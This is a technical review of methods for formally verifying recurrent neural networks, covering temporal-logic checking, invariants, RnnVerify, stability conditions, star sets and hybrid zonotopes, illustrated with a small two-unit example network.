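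The experiments came two years later in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025), which extends the method to several agents in one environment and to all of linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL expresses statements about sequences of states using operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". Users can nest these operators, for example to state that an agent always eventually returns to its base.

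Their program first tries interval arithmetic or linear bounds, which are cheap to compute. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it turns to the MILP encoding, where the same bounds still help. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that receives two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 and has the memory unit

$$z_t = \max(y_1 - y_2 + z_{t-1},\ 0), \qquad y_1 = \max(x_2 - x_1,\ 0), \qquad y_2 = \max(x_1 + x_2,\ 0)$$

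Interval arithmetic puts $y_1$ between 0 and 1 and $y_2$ between 0 and 2, so the upper bound on $z$ rises by 1 at every step. By step 3 it is 3, which is too high to prove that $z$ stays at or below 2. But the bounds also show that $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so the ReLU in $y_2$ is always active and the solver doesn't need a binary variable for it. With one fewer case distinction, the solver can prove that $z$ is always 0, because $y_1$ never exceeds $y_2$.

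How much this helps depends on the horizon. Hosseini and colleagues trained an agent with two recurrent layers of 32 units to land a spacecraft in wind, and asked whether the spacecraft's tilt would be within a given limit after one to ten steps. Bounds alone were enough to answer every question about the first two steps in a fraction of a second, but none beyond the third. At ten steps, using the bounds to remove binary variables cut the solving time to roughly a quarter, and the program took between 396 and 553 seconds.

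For several agents, Hosseini and colleagues used a task in which two or four agents have to cover landmarks without colliding, each controlled by a network with two layers of eight units. Checking time grew almost exponentially with the horizon, which went up to nine steps. The results for this task contain an error. They report that the first agent begins a stay of $t$ steps at the landmarks within the first $t$ steps, but that it fails to reach a landmark within another $t$ steps from each of the first $t$ steps. Under their definitions this is impossible, because the stay always includes a moment within the next $t$ steps from each of those steps. Perhaps they swapped the labels of the two properties.

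### What finite paths can settle about all time

A search over finitely many steps can answer some questions about an unlimited future. If it shows that every path reaches the target within 20 steps, it proves that every path eventually reaches the target. If it finds one path that violates a condition at step 5, it refutes the claim that the condition always holds.

Hosseini and colleagues try to refute "eventually" by looking for a lasso, a path that returns to an earlier state without having reached the target. Both the environment and the hidden state have to repeat exactly, since an agent with a different memory could act differently the next time. The two-unit network has a lasso when the first input is 1 and the rest are 0. It goes through (1,0), (2,2), (0,0) and (0,0) again, so it will never enter (1,1). The search needs exact sets of states, because two over-approximations can overlap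 in a state that never occurs.

They tried these searches on a pendulum that had to swing up from an uncertain starting position, using three networks and four definitions of "upright", which made twelve cases. Bounds alone settled none of them. For the network with two layers of ten units, the program exceeded its limit of 10,000 seconds in three of the four cases.

Proving that a property always holds requires an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave. Hosseini and colleagues searched for invariants for a cart that balances a pole, with four limits on the pole's angle. For a network with two layers of 16 units, they proved in under 12 seconds per limit that the pole stays balanced forever. They found violations of all four limits within 3 seconds for a network with a single layer of 16 units.

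The program had more trouble with a single layer of 32 units. It proved the strictest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds. This also proves the three looser limits, since a pole that never leans further than π/40 never leans further than π/30. But when the program checked the looser limits separately, it ran out of time on two and took more than two hours on the third.

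## Can one proof cover every time step?

A proof about an unrolled network covers only the time steps that were unrolled. An invariant is a set of states that contains the starting states and that no step leaves, so if it avoids the unsafe set, the network is safe at every step. Programmers reason about loops in the same way, by showing that a statement is true before the loop starts and that each pass keeps it true.

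Write $F(h, x)$ for the state that follows $h$ on input $x$, $\mathcal{X}$ for the admissible inputs and $U$ for the unsafe set. A set $I$ proves safety for all time if

$$\mathcal{H}_0 \subseteq I, \qquad F(h, x) \in I \ \text{ for all } h \in I,\ x \in \mathcal{X}, \qquad I \cap U = \emptyset$$

A verifier can check this by examining a single step, but it must do so from every state in $I$, including states that the network never enters. Invariants are hard to find because a set can contain every reachable state and no unsafe ones, yet still fail if one of its unreachable states leads outside the set.

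### The shape of the set

The two-unit network is an example. Its first input is between −1 and 1, the rest are 0, and the claim is that $p$ never exceeds 2. The proof starts from the states at step 1. A box, which limits each unit separately, has to contain both $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, so it also contains $(c, 0)$, where $c$ is the box's upper limit on $p$. The next state after $(c, 0)$ is $(2c, 2c)$, which is outside the box, so no box of any size is an invariant.

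The segment from (0,0) to (2,2), where both units are equal, is an invariant from step 2 on, because every state on it leads to (0,0). To include step 1, we can take the box from 0 to 2 and add the condition $p - q \le 1$. After any state in this set, both units have the same value, which is at most 2, so the next state is also in the set. Adding this one slanted side is enough to prove the claim for every time step, which a verifier limited to boxes could never do.

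Hosseini and colleagues, who proved that a cart keeps its pole balanced, derive the shape from the network. Their first search begins with the starting set and adds the states reached after one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. For the two-unit network, it ends when it reaches (0,0) for the second time. The second search begins with every conceivable state and applies the update until all remaining states satisfy the property. Only the first few steps from the real start must then be checked separately. With zero input, two updates take any state of the two-unit network to (0,0), so this search also ends quickly. Neither search is guaranteed to end, however. The running sum of the one-unit network can grow at every step, so the first search always finds new states, and the second succeeds only if the network loses enough information about where it started. The program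 therefore stops at a limit set by the user and returns "unknown".

### Bounds that grow with time

Jacoby and colleagues instead choose the shape of the bounds in advance. Their tool, RnnVerify, looks for a lower and an upper bound on each memory unit, both proportional to the number of steps so far. This suits a running sum, which has no fixed upper limit.

RnnVerify replaces the feedback connection of each memory unit with an ordinary input that has the same weights, and adds an input $t$ for the current time step. Jacoby and colleagues call the result a snapshot network because it describes a single moment of the run. It is a feedforward network with one more neuron than the original, regardless of the number of time steps. The invariant limits the inputs that replace the feedback connections to values that the memory could have at step $t$.

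In the RnnVerify paper's one-unit example, the inputs are between −3 and 3, and the output must stay below 16 for five steps. The candidate bound on $m$, the memory value entering step $t$, is $m \le 3(t-1)$. It holds at step 1, where both sides are 0. RnnVerify then uses Marabou, a verifier for feedforward networks, to check whether the unit's new value can exceed $3t$ if the bound holds at step $t$. It can't, because $m + 3 \le 3t$, so the bound is an invariant. Marabou also checks whether the output can reach 16 for any $t$ from 1 to 5. The memory entering step 5 is at most 12, so the output is at most 15, and the property holds.

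For a single memory unit, RnnVerify finds the slope of the bound by binary search. If the bound fails the one-step check, the slope is too small. If it passes but does not imply the property, the slope is too large. A search between −10 and 10 would need five attempts for this example:

| Slope tried | Does the bound pass the one-step check? | Highest output it allows at step 5 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
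| 0 | no | – | try a larger slope |
| 5 | yes | 23 | try a smaller slope |
| 2.5 | no | – | try a larger slope |
| 3.75 | yes | 18 | try a smaller slope |
| 3.125 | yes | 15.5 | property proved |

Binary search no longer works when several units in a layer influence each other. Jacoby and colleagues give an example with two units, inputs between −3 and 3, and three steps:

$$a_t = \max(a_{t-1} + b_{t-1} - x_t,\ 0), \qquad b_t = \max(b_{t-1} - a_{t-1} + x_t,\ 0)$$

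If $b$ were always 0, a slope of 8 would be enough for $a$. But the input alone can raise $b$ by 3, so $b$ needs a slope of at least 3. With a slope of 8 for $a$, the bounds would then allow $16 + 6 + 3 = 25$ at the third step, which is above the limit of 24, so $a$ needs a slope of 9. RnnVerify therefore searches for all the slopes of a layer at once with mixed-integer linear programming, which RNSVerify uses for whole unrolled networks. The solver either returns the tightest slopes that pass for every step up to the horizon or shows that none exist. The mixed-integer program grows with the horizon but covers only one layer at a time. If the slopes are too loose to prove the property, RnnVerify searches for tighter ones.

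A true bound can still fail the one-step check, as an example in the paper's appendix unintentionally shows. A second unit adds up the values of the first, which are at most 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 over five steps. Jacoby and colleagues bound the second unit by $9t$ after $t$ steps, which is true because the unit is at most 18 after three steps and 45 after five. But if all weights are 1, as their calculation suggests, the bound is not an invariant. It allows 27 after three steps, and adding the first unit's maximum of 12 at the fourth step gives 39, above the bound of 36. The smallest slope that passes for all five steps is 15, which allows an output of 75 and so cannot prove the example's property, that the output stays below 60.

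For the two-unit network, no slope works beyond step 2. If $p$ can be as high as $\alpha t$ while $q$ is 0, the next value can be $2\alpha t$, which is more than $\alpha(t+1)$ for every $t$ above 1. This fails because the bounds treat each unit separately. The bounds also keep rising after the memory has levelled off. Jacoby and colleagues give this as the reason RnnVerify proved fewer properties at longer horizons. A violation in the snapshot network may therefore be spurious, and if no tighter slopes help, the answer is "unknown".

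RnnVerify also requires a horizon for every query. The bound $3(t-1)$ happens to be valid at every step, but it keeps growing, so it cannot prove that an output stays below a fixed limit forever. A bound with slope 0 would not grow, but it could prove a fixed limit only for a unit that stays at 0.

### Polytopes for a network that makes decisions

A polytope is a bounded set described by finitely many linear inequalities, and its sides can be slanted. The cut-off box for the two-unit network is one example. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) uses polytopes to study a network trained on a task from neuroscience. In the original experiment, people or animals watch dots that move at random with a slight overall drift to the left or right, then report the direction of the drift by moving their eyes.

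The network has seven memory units and runs for 110 steps: 10 before the dots appear, 50 while they move and 50 for the response. One input is the noisy evidence at each step, and its sign gives the direction. The other input switches from 0 to 1 when the response is due. The network has made a choice if its last ten outputs are all at least 0.5 or all at most −0.5.

Zhang and colleagues define three properties and test two of them. The first is that the network chooses correctly whenever all the evidence points the same way and has at least a given strength. The second is that it still chooses correctly if a single strong sample points the other way. This matters for neuroscience because researchers disagree about whether people add up evidence over time or react to isolated bursts of it. The untested property concerns changes of mind during the last steps.

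The method starts by computing exact sets. Over a polytope of states, some ReLUs may be active in one part and inactive in another. A solver lists the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that can occur, and each produces a separate polytope at the next step. In the paper's example with two units, three of the four combinations are possible, so one polytope becomes three. If every polytope split this way at every step, there would be more than 14 million after 15 steps.

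Once the analysis finds an invariant, a set of states that no step leaves, it can stop following the polytope. Zhang and colleagues compute where one step takes the polytope. If any of the new states fall outside it, they enlarge the polytope to include them and try again. They stop when the polytope is invariant or when it grows into the unsafe region. They enlarge the polytope by moving its faces outward and then cutting off whatever lies outside the smallest box around the old and new states.

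On the two-unit network, this simple enlargement fails at first. The smallest polytope that contains the states of step 1 is the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and one step takes it to the segment from (0,0) to (2,2). Moving the slanted face outward produces the full square from 0 to 2, whose size then doubles every time. The convex hull of the triangle and the segment, the smallest polytope containing both, would have been an invariant straight away. Zhang and colleagues avoid convex hulls because they take a lot of computation and the process might never converge. Instead, when the enlargement fails, they take one exact step and start again from there. Here that gives the segment, which is an invariant.

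Each invariant applies to one phase of the task, because the inputs change between phases. It holds for any number of steps within that phase, so a longer response period would not require a new proof.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first property on 30 ranges of evidence, with a limit of 100 minutes each. It was false for three ranges, all with the weakest positive evidence, around 0.001. They compared exact polytopes, the same method with invariants, and a variant that merges polytopes once there are more than 50 and separates them again if the result is too coarse. They also ran NNV, an existing tool that uses star sets, which consist of a centre plus weighted basis vectors with linear constraints on the weights. The table shows how many ranges each method solved. The paper gives a total of 25 for merging, although its figures for the three groups add up to 26.

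| Ranges | Total | Exact polytopes | With merging | With invariants | NNV, exact | NNV, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable by interval arithmetic | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Harder, positive evidence | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Harder, negative evidence | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 30 | 23 | 25 | 27 | 19 | 25 |

The two harder groups cause different problems. With positive evidence, the number of polytopes grows rapidly, and invariants help because the verifier can stop following the polytopes they cover. Invariants cut the average time on these eight ranges from 3,105 to 1,134 seconds, with unsolved ranges counted as 6,000 seconds. With negative evidence, the polytopes themselves become too complicated, reaching about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. Star sets do not list the faces, so NNV solved these ranges in half a second on average. But an invariant requires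 checking whether one set lies inside another, and to do that NNV has to convert its star sets back to ordinary polytopes.

The second property was harder. Of 48 cases, the invariant method solved 23 and exact NNV solved 29. Zhang and colleagues also report that each method solved four cases the other did not, which cannot be right, because the totals would then be equal.

These computations use rounded numbers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the solver's errors, though they consider the effect insignificant. They also tried Spacer, a program verifier that computes exactly and works backward from violations. It could solve variants of the first property but took more than 20 hours, mainly because of the exact arithmetic.

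### Stability as a bound for all time

Control engineers can bound the states for all time without searching for an invariant, if they can show that the network is input-to-state stable (ISS). This means that every run satisfies

$$\|h_t\| \le \beta(\|h_0\|, t) + \gamma\big(\max_k \|x_k\|\big)$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of a vector. The term $\beta$ depends on the starting state and shrinks to zero over time. The term $\gamma$ depends only on the largest input. If the inputs are bounded, then so are the states at every step, and the starting state eventually stops mattering.

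For ReLU networks without bias, the largest row sum $s$ of absolute values in $W_h$, which also limits how interval errors grow, gives a simple test. If we measure a vector by its largest component, an input can add at most $r$ to any unit and $s$ is below 1, then

$$\|h_t\| \le s^t\,\|h_0\| + \frac{r}{1-s}$$

which is an ISS bound. For the two-unit network with 0.2 in place of every 2 and all inputs from −1 to 1, $s = 0.4$ and $r = 1$, so neither unit ever exceeds 1.67 when the network starts at zero.

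$p$ never exceeds 1.5, but this bound is too loose to prove it. The test adds the absolute values of the two recurrent weights, although the network subtracts $q$ from $p$. A box that limits both units to 1.25 is an invariant, since $0.2 \times 1.25 + 1 = 1.25$, and it proves the property. An ISS bound also treats all directions alike. It limits the size of the state but gives no information about which units are large together, and a proof about the difference between two outputs may need that information.

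A network can also fail the test and still be stable. With the original weights, $s$ is 4, so the test gives no bound. Yet if the network starts at zero and every input is between −1 and 1, the difference $p - q$ never exceeds 2, so neither unit exceeds 5.

For LSTM networks, the conditions involve the gates. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, give this one for inputs between −1 and 1:

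$$\bar\sigma_f + \bar\sigma_z\,\bar\sigma_i\,\|U_r\| < 1$$

Here $\bar\sigma_f$, $\bar\sigma_i$ and $\bar\sigma_z$ are upper bounds, computed from the weights, on the gates that keep old content, write new content and pass content on. $U_r$ contains the weights through which the old hidden state influences new content. If the bounds are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, then $\|U_r\|$ must be below 0.16. A network that keeps most of its old content can therefore meet the condition only if the weights in $U_r$ are small.

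An LSTM does not need this condition to have bounded states. With the same limits, each step keeps at most 0.9 of the old content and adds at most 0.8, so from a zero start the content never exceeds 8. The hidden state always lies between −1 and 1. When the condition holds, the influence of the starting state also fades, and smaller inputs give a smaller bound.

Engineers can check such a condition after training or impose it during training. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, imposed a similar condition on a five-cell network that models how a chemical plant neutralises acid. Its predictions still achieved a 98% fit on validation data. To check safety, they estimated the range of outputs from samples, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. They did not use the bound that follows from ISS because they feared it would be too conservative.

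Incremental ISS is a stronger property that requires the distance between the states of two runs to shrink to a level that depends only on how much their inputs differ. A small disturbance of the inputs can then shift the state only by a limited amount, which is a form of robustness for sequences of any length. But two runs with the same inputs must also end up in the same state, wherever they started. The decision network of Zhang and colleagues has to keep its choice while receiving identical inputs throughout the response period, so incremental ISS would make it lose that choice if the period were long enough. The 2021 survey warns against imposing stability on a model of an unstable system, since the model may then be poor.

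Later work tries to prove stability for more of the networks that are stable. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, derive a less restrictive condition for a broad class of recurrent networks. For some architectures it becomes a linear matrix inequality, which standard optimisation software can check. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*, use such an inequality for ReLU systems. If the inequality has no solution, the system may still be stable, but they show that the solver's output can sometimes prove it unstable. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) adds constraints that link a ReLU's behaviour at different time steps, so far only for systems with a single ReLU.

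Invariants can also improve these tests. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) first confines an LSTM's state to an invariant set, then tests stability only inside that set. More networks pass this test than pass an earlier one that did not use the set, presumably because the gates vary less over a smaller set of states.

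## Can the reachable set be computed step by step?

An invariant covers every time step at once, but the search for one can fail even when the network is safe. If a fixed number of time steps is enough, a verifier can instead start with the set of possible states and compute the reachable set one step at a time. Interval arithmetic represents each set as a box, which loses the relations between memory units. Star sets and hybrid zonotopes keep these relations, and both can represent the reachable set of a ReLU network exactly. But the exact set may consist of a huge number of convex pieces, which the two methods handle differently.

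### One time step with star sets

A star set, or star, with centre $c$ and basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ contains all the points

$$h = c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \quad \text{with} \quad C\alpha \le d$$

The weights $\alpha_i$, also called predicate variables, must satisfy the linear constraints $C\alpha \le d$. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) explains that stars suit neural networks because two frequent operations on them take little computation.

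Two operations on a star set take little computation. The first is the affine map, which multiplies every point by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. The new centre is $Wc + b$, the new basis vectors are $Wv_i$, and the constraints stay the same. Masara (2023), in *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, contrasts this with polytopes written as lists of inequalities, which have no known polynomial-time algorithm for the same operation. The second is cutting the star with a linear inequality, which adds one constraint on the weights and leaves the centre and basis vectors unchanged.

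A recurrent network also has to combine its old hidden state with a new input. Tran and colleagues do this with the Minkowski sum, written $\oplus$, which contains every sum of a point from one set and a point from another:

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W_h \mathcal{H}_{t-1} + b) \oplus W_x \mathcal{X}_t\big)$$

For two stars, the verifier adds the centres, puts the two lists of basis vectors together and keeps the constraints of both.

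Suppose the two-unit network from the earlier examples is in a state $(\alpha, 0)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the next input $\beta$ can be anything from −1 to 1. The recurrent weights turn the old state into $(2\alpha, 2\alpha)$, and the input adds $(\beta, -\beta)$. Before ReLU, the new states are all the points $(2\alpha + \beta,\ 2\alpha - \beta)$. The star still has a separate weight for each input, so it records how both units depend on both inputs.

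The Minkowski sum pairs every old state with every new input. This is exact when the inputs don't depend on the state, but in a closed loop it adds states that cannot occur. If the two-unit network receives its own output $p - q$ as the next input, the state (0.5, 0) always receives the input 0.5 and leads to (1.5, 0.5). The Minkowski sum would also pair (0.5, 0) with the input 0 and produce (1, 1), which this closed loop never reaches. For control systems with linear dynamics, *NNV* (2020), which presents the verification tool of that name, avoids the problem by describing the system's state and the controller's action with the same predicate variables, so that each state is combined only with actions computed from it.

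### Splitting at each unstable ReLU

The verifier applies ReLU to one memory unit at a time. If the unit's value has the same sign throughout the star, one affine map is enough. If the sign varies, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier cuts the star in two. It leaves the part with non-negative values unchanged and sets the unit to zero in the other part.

In the two-unit network, the states before ReLU at step 1 are $(\alpha, -\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the first input. The ReLU for $p$ splits them at $\alpha = 0$. The ReLU for $q$ causes no further split, because the sign of $-\alpha$ is fixed in each part. This leaves two stars, the segment from (0,0) to (1,0) and the segment from (0,0) to (0,1). Their union is exactly the reachable set.

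If all later inputs are 0, both stars have shrunk to the point (0,0) by step 3. The algorithm doesn't compare stars, so it continues with two identical copies. If the second input is also free, each star splits into three at step 2, which makes six.

Because the star's weights still represent the original inputs, the verifier can trace a violation back to the inputs that caused it. To find how the network reaches (1,1) at step 2, it intersects the star $(2\alpha, 2\alpha)$ with that point and gets the first input, $\alpha = 0.5$. Tran and colleagues prove that exact stars give all violating input sequences this way. A solver that looks for a single counterexample provides much less information, especially about how common violations are.

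### How many stars there are

Each memory unit can double the number of stars at every step. With $n$ memory units and $k$ outputs that also pass through ReLU, the output set at step $T$ therefore consists of at most

$$2^{Tn + k}$$

stars. The stars themselves also become more complicated. Each input number at each step adds a predicate variable, and each split adds a constraint. The method doesn't build an unrolled network, but its description of the states still grows with the horizon.

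Tran and colleagues measured the growth on a small network with one recurrent layer from the benchmarks of Jacoby and colleagues. They used 25 random inputs of 40 numbers each, repeated each input at every step, and allowed disturbances of up to 0.01. The table shows four of the 25 cases.

| Steps | Stars, input 24 | Time, input 24 | Stars, input 22 | Stars, input 8 | Stars, input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
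| 5 | 3 | 0.05 s | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 34 | 1.21 s | 32 | 14 | 1 |
| 15 | 377 | 19.17 s | 128 | 14 | 1 |
| 20 | 4,181 | 377.53 s | 1,024 | 14 | 1 |

For input 24, the number of stars grew by a factor of about 1.62 per step, far below the worst case. The paper doesn't give the number of memory units, but even a single one could produce more than a million stars in 20 steps, before counting the outputs. Ten of the 25 inputs still had only one star after 20 steps. All 25 cases use the same network and disturbance size, so the network's size and the horizon alone do not determine how hard a case is.

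The four counts for input 24 are all Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it). Tran and colleagues don't comment on this. The number of on-off sequences of a given length in which "off" never occurs twice in a row is always a Fibonacci number, so perhaps one memory unit in this network can be inactive for only one step at a time.

Even this slower growth is exponential. If it continued, input 24 would produce about 63 million stars after 40 steps. The time per star also rose, from under 0.02 seconds at five steps to 0.09 at 20, presumably because each star had more variables and constraints. At 0.09 seconds per star, 40 steps would take more than two months. The exact method was about ten times faster than RNSVerify at 20 steps, but exponential growth soon outweighs any constant speed-up.

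### One triangle instead of two branches

To avoid splitting, a verifier can enclose both branches of an unstable ReLU in a single convex set. If the input $z$ ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, three inequalities limit the output $y$:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

On a graph of $y$ against $z$, they describe the triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. It is the smallest convex set that contains both branches, but it also contains points that are not on the graph of ReLU. For example, when $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5 for the input 0, although the true output is 0.

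Tran and colleagues add one new predicate variable, with these three constraints, for each unstable ReLU. This lets them keep a single star at every step, which over-approximates the reachable set.

This relaxation can prove properties that intervals cannot. At step 1 of the two-unit network, the upper limits are $(1 + x_1)/2$ for $p$ and $(1 - x_1)/2$ for $q$. These limits add up to 1, so the relaxed star is the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). It excludes (1,1), which the square from interval arithmetic includes. The next table gives upper bounds on each unit when the first input is free and the rest are 0.

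| Step | Exact | Triangle relaxation | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

At step 2 both units receive the same number, somewhere between −2 and 2, so their true outputs are equal. The relaxation gives each output its own variable, so they no longer have to be equal. When the number is 0, the relaxation allows each output to be anything from 0 to 1, so they can differ by 1. The network doubles this difference, which gives the bound of 2 at step 3. The same calculation repeats at every later step, so the bound stays at 2. The pair of parallel lines that many verifiers use for ReLU gave a bound of 3 on this network. The triangle gives a tighter bound because it applies two lower limits at once, $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$.

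### How precisely to compute the ranges

The triangle depends on the bounds $l$ and $u$, which the verifier must compute for every memory unit at every step. It can find them exactly for a given star by solving two linear programs, one for the smallest value and one for the largest. A faster estimate uses only the range of each weight and ignores the constraints between weights.

The two-unit network with a free second input shows the difference. In one of its six stars at step 2, $p = 2\alpha + \beta$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ is at least $2\alpha$. The estimate ignores the last condition and gives a range of −1 to 3 for $p$. The linear programs include that condition and give the true range, 0 to 2.

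Tran and colleagues let the user combine linear programming with estimates through a relaxation factor between 0 and 1. At 0, the verifier computes every range by linear programming, and at 1 it uses only estimates. (Their pseudocode mistakenly reverses this scale.) At values in between, the verifier uses linear programming only for the units with the largest triangles, which are likely to add the most error.

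The triangle's area is $-lu/2$, but they rank units by $u(u - l)/2$, which is larger by $u^2/2$. A unit with a range from −0.1 to 4 therefore ranks above one with a range from −2 to 2, although its triangle is only a tenth as large. This doesn't affect soundness, but the verifier may solve linear programs for the wrong units.

The next table shows how the factor affects verification of a speaker-recognition network with two recurrent layers of four units each, followed by five feedforward layers. Each entry gives the number of inputs, out of 25, for which the method proved robustness, and the time it took.

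| Steps | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 in 0.07 s | 25 in 0.06 s | 22 in 0.02 s |
| 10 | 25 in 4.17 s | 23 in 6.58 s | 14 in 0.05 s |
| 15 | 25 in 69.82 s | 17 in 113.62 s | 13 in 0.14 s |
| 20 | 21 in 509.02 s | 15 in 436.16 s | 12 in 0.43 s |

At 20 steps, using estimates alone (a factor of 1) is over a thousand times faster than a factor of 0, but it proves robustness for barely half as many inputs. At 10 and 15 steps, the middle setting was slower than a factor of 0 and also proved robustness for fewer inputs. One likely reason is that looser ranges make more ReLUs appear unstable, and each of these adds a variable and three constraints to all later linear programs. Across six networks and all horizons from 2 to 20, the method proved 2,463 of 2,850 cases with a factor of 0 and 1,978 with a factor of 1.

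Computation can still take a long time with a single star. With a factor of 0, the time for this network grew about sevenfold between 15 and 20 steps, although the method never split a star.

### Smaller stars

Zhang and Xu credit Choi and colleagues with making the star method more scalable in 2025 by using sparse star sets. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a newer verification tool, describes how this representation saves memory. It removes basis vectors that depend on others and stores only the non-zero entries of the constraint matrix. It can also discard predicate variables based on their depth, which is how far back they entered the computation.

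For the two-unit network, most of the entries in an ordinary star are zeros. The relaxation replaces both memory units with new variables at every step. After 100 steps the star has 201 variables, one for the first input and two for each step, but the current state depends directly on only the last two. The other 199 have basis vectors of zero and affect it only through the constraints. There are 600 constraints, three for each ReLU, and each involves at most three variables, the new output and the two old memory values. So only 1,396 of the 120,600 entries in the constraint matrix, about 1.2%, are non-zero.

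Leaving out zeros loses no information, but discarding old variables can loosen the bounds because those variables link the current memory units. Discarding all of these links and keeping only each unit's range would reduce the set to a box. In a small test of the StarV tool on two gated networks over two time steps, sparse stars proved the most cases when a linear programming solver computed the ranges. They proved the fewest when the tool estimated the ranges and also discarded variables by depth.

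### Many pieces in one set

A hybrid zonotope avoids the growing list of stars by putting all the pieces into one description. It has a centre $c$ and two kinds of weights. The continuous weights $\xi_i$ range from −1 to 1, while the binary weights $\zeta_j$ can only be −1 or 1:

$$h = c + G\xi + B\zeta \quad \text{with} \quad A\xi + D\zeta = e$$

The columns of the matrix $G$ are the continuous generators, and those of $B$ are the binary generators. Both act like basis vectors. Fixing the binary weights gives a convex set, possibly empty, so a hybrid zonotope with nine binary weights can represent up to $2^9 = 512$ convex pieces.

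The two segments that the two-unit network can reach at step 1 fit into one hybrid zonotope with a single binary weight:

$$p = \frac{1 + \xi_1}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{1 + \xi_2}{2}, \qquad \xi_1 + \xi_3 = \zeta - 1, \qquad \xi_2 + \xi_4 = -\zeta - 1$$

If $\zeta = 1$, the last equation forces $\xi_2$ to be −1, so $q = 0$ and $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If $\zeta = -1$, then $p = 0$ and $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If $\zeta$ could also take values between −1 and 1, the set would grow to the whole triangle between the two segments.

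Zhang and Xu use this representation for recurrent networks in a closed loop. In their general construction, each unstable ReLU adds four continuous weights, one binary weight and three equality constraints. The description therefore grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs, while the number of pieces can double with each one.

However, a verifier still has to deal with the pieces when it uses the set. Checking whether a hybrid zonotope contains an unsafe state requires mixed-integer linear programming, as in RNSVerify, and the solver may have to search through a large share of the combinations. With exact stars, the verifier lists all the pieces in advance and then needs only a linear program for each. With a hybrid zonotope, it postpones this work until it checks a property, which saves computation if the solver can rule out many pieces together.

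### Reading one set in both directions

For each step $t$, Zhang and Xu compute a state-pair set $\mathcal{S}_t$. It contains all pairs $(x_1, x_t)$ of a starting state and the state that the closed loop reaches from it at step $t$. These are states of the controlled system, such as positions and velocities, and the network's hidden state starts at zero. The forward reachable set from a starting set $\mathcal{X}_1$ and the backward reachable set of a target $\mathcal{T}$ both follow from the same pairs:

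$$\mathcal{R}_t = \{x_t : (x_1, x_t) \in \mathcal{S}_t,\ x_1 \in \mathcal{X}_1\}, \qquad \mathcal{P}_t = \{x_1 : (x_1, x_t) \in \mathcal{S}_t,\ x_t \in \mathcal{T}\}$$

The two-unit network in a closed loop gives a state-pair set small enough to draw. Its first input $x_1$ is the starting state, and each output becomes the next state. At step 3 the state is $2x_1$ if $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the pairs form a bent line. Starting states from 0.2 to 0.4 lead to states from 0.4 to 0.8. The backward reachable set of the target from 1 to 1.5 is the interval from 0.5 to 0.75. The target 0 has a much larger backward reachable set, from −1 to 0, because the network maps all these starting states to 0.

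To build these sets, Zhang and Xu must combine only values that come from the same starting state. The Minkowski sum would not ensure this, because it allows any combination of a layer's previous hidden state and the current output of the layer below. They instead define a "constrained product", which stacks the two vectors and reuses their shared weights and constraints. A pair of hidden states that would require different starting states violates these constraints and is excluded, so the state-pair set is exact.

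Zhang and Xu regard backward reachability for recurrent networks as largely unexplored. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, an earlier paper from their group by Zhang, Zhang and Xu, computes over-approximated backward sets for other control systems. The star method of Tran and colleagues can also work backward from a violation to find all input sequences that cause it. But it assumes free inputs and a known initial hidden state, whereas Zhang and Xu find starting states for a system whose output determines what happens next.

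A forward check takes less computation than a backward search over all possible starting states. Its state-pair set only has to cover the starting set, while the backward search needs pairs for the whole domain, where more ReLUs are likely to be unstable.

### A limit on binary weights

The user can limit the number of binary weights to $N_b$. Zhang and Xu rank all unstable ReLUs by the area of their triangle, $-lu/2$, and treat the $N_b$ largest exactly. For the others, they let the binary weight take any value from −1 to 1, which turns the two branches into the triangle. This gives the solver fewer cases to distinguish, but it doesn't make the description smaller, because each relaxed unit has five continuous weights instead of four continuous and one binary.

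Zhang and Xu's ranking covers all layers and time steps together, while Tran and colleagues decide layer by layer which ranges to compute precisely. With a single ranking, the whole allowance can go to the steps with the largest triangles. But a triangle at step 1 gets the same score as an equally large one at step 5, even though early errors tend to do more harm. Zhang and Xu note that other ranking rules could replace theirs.

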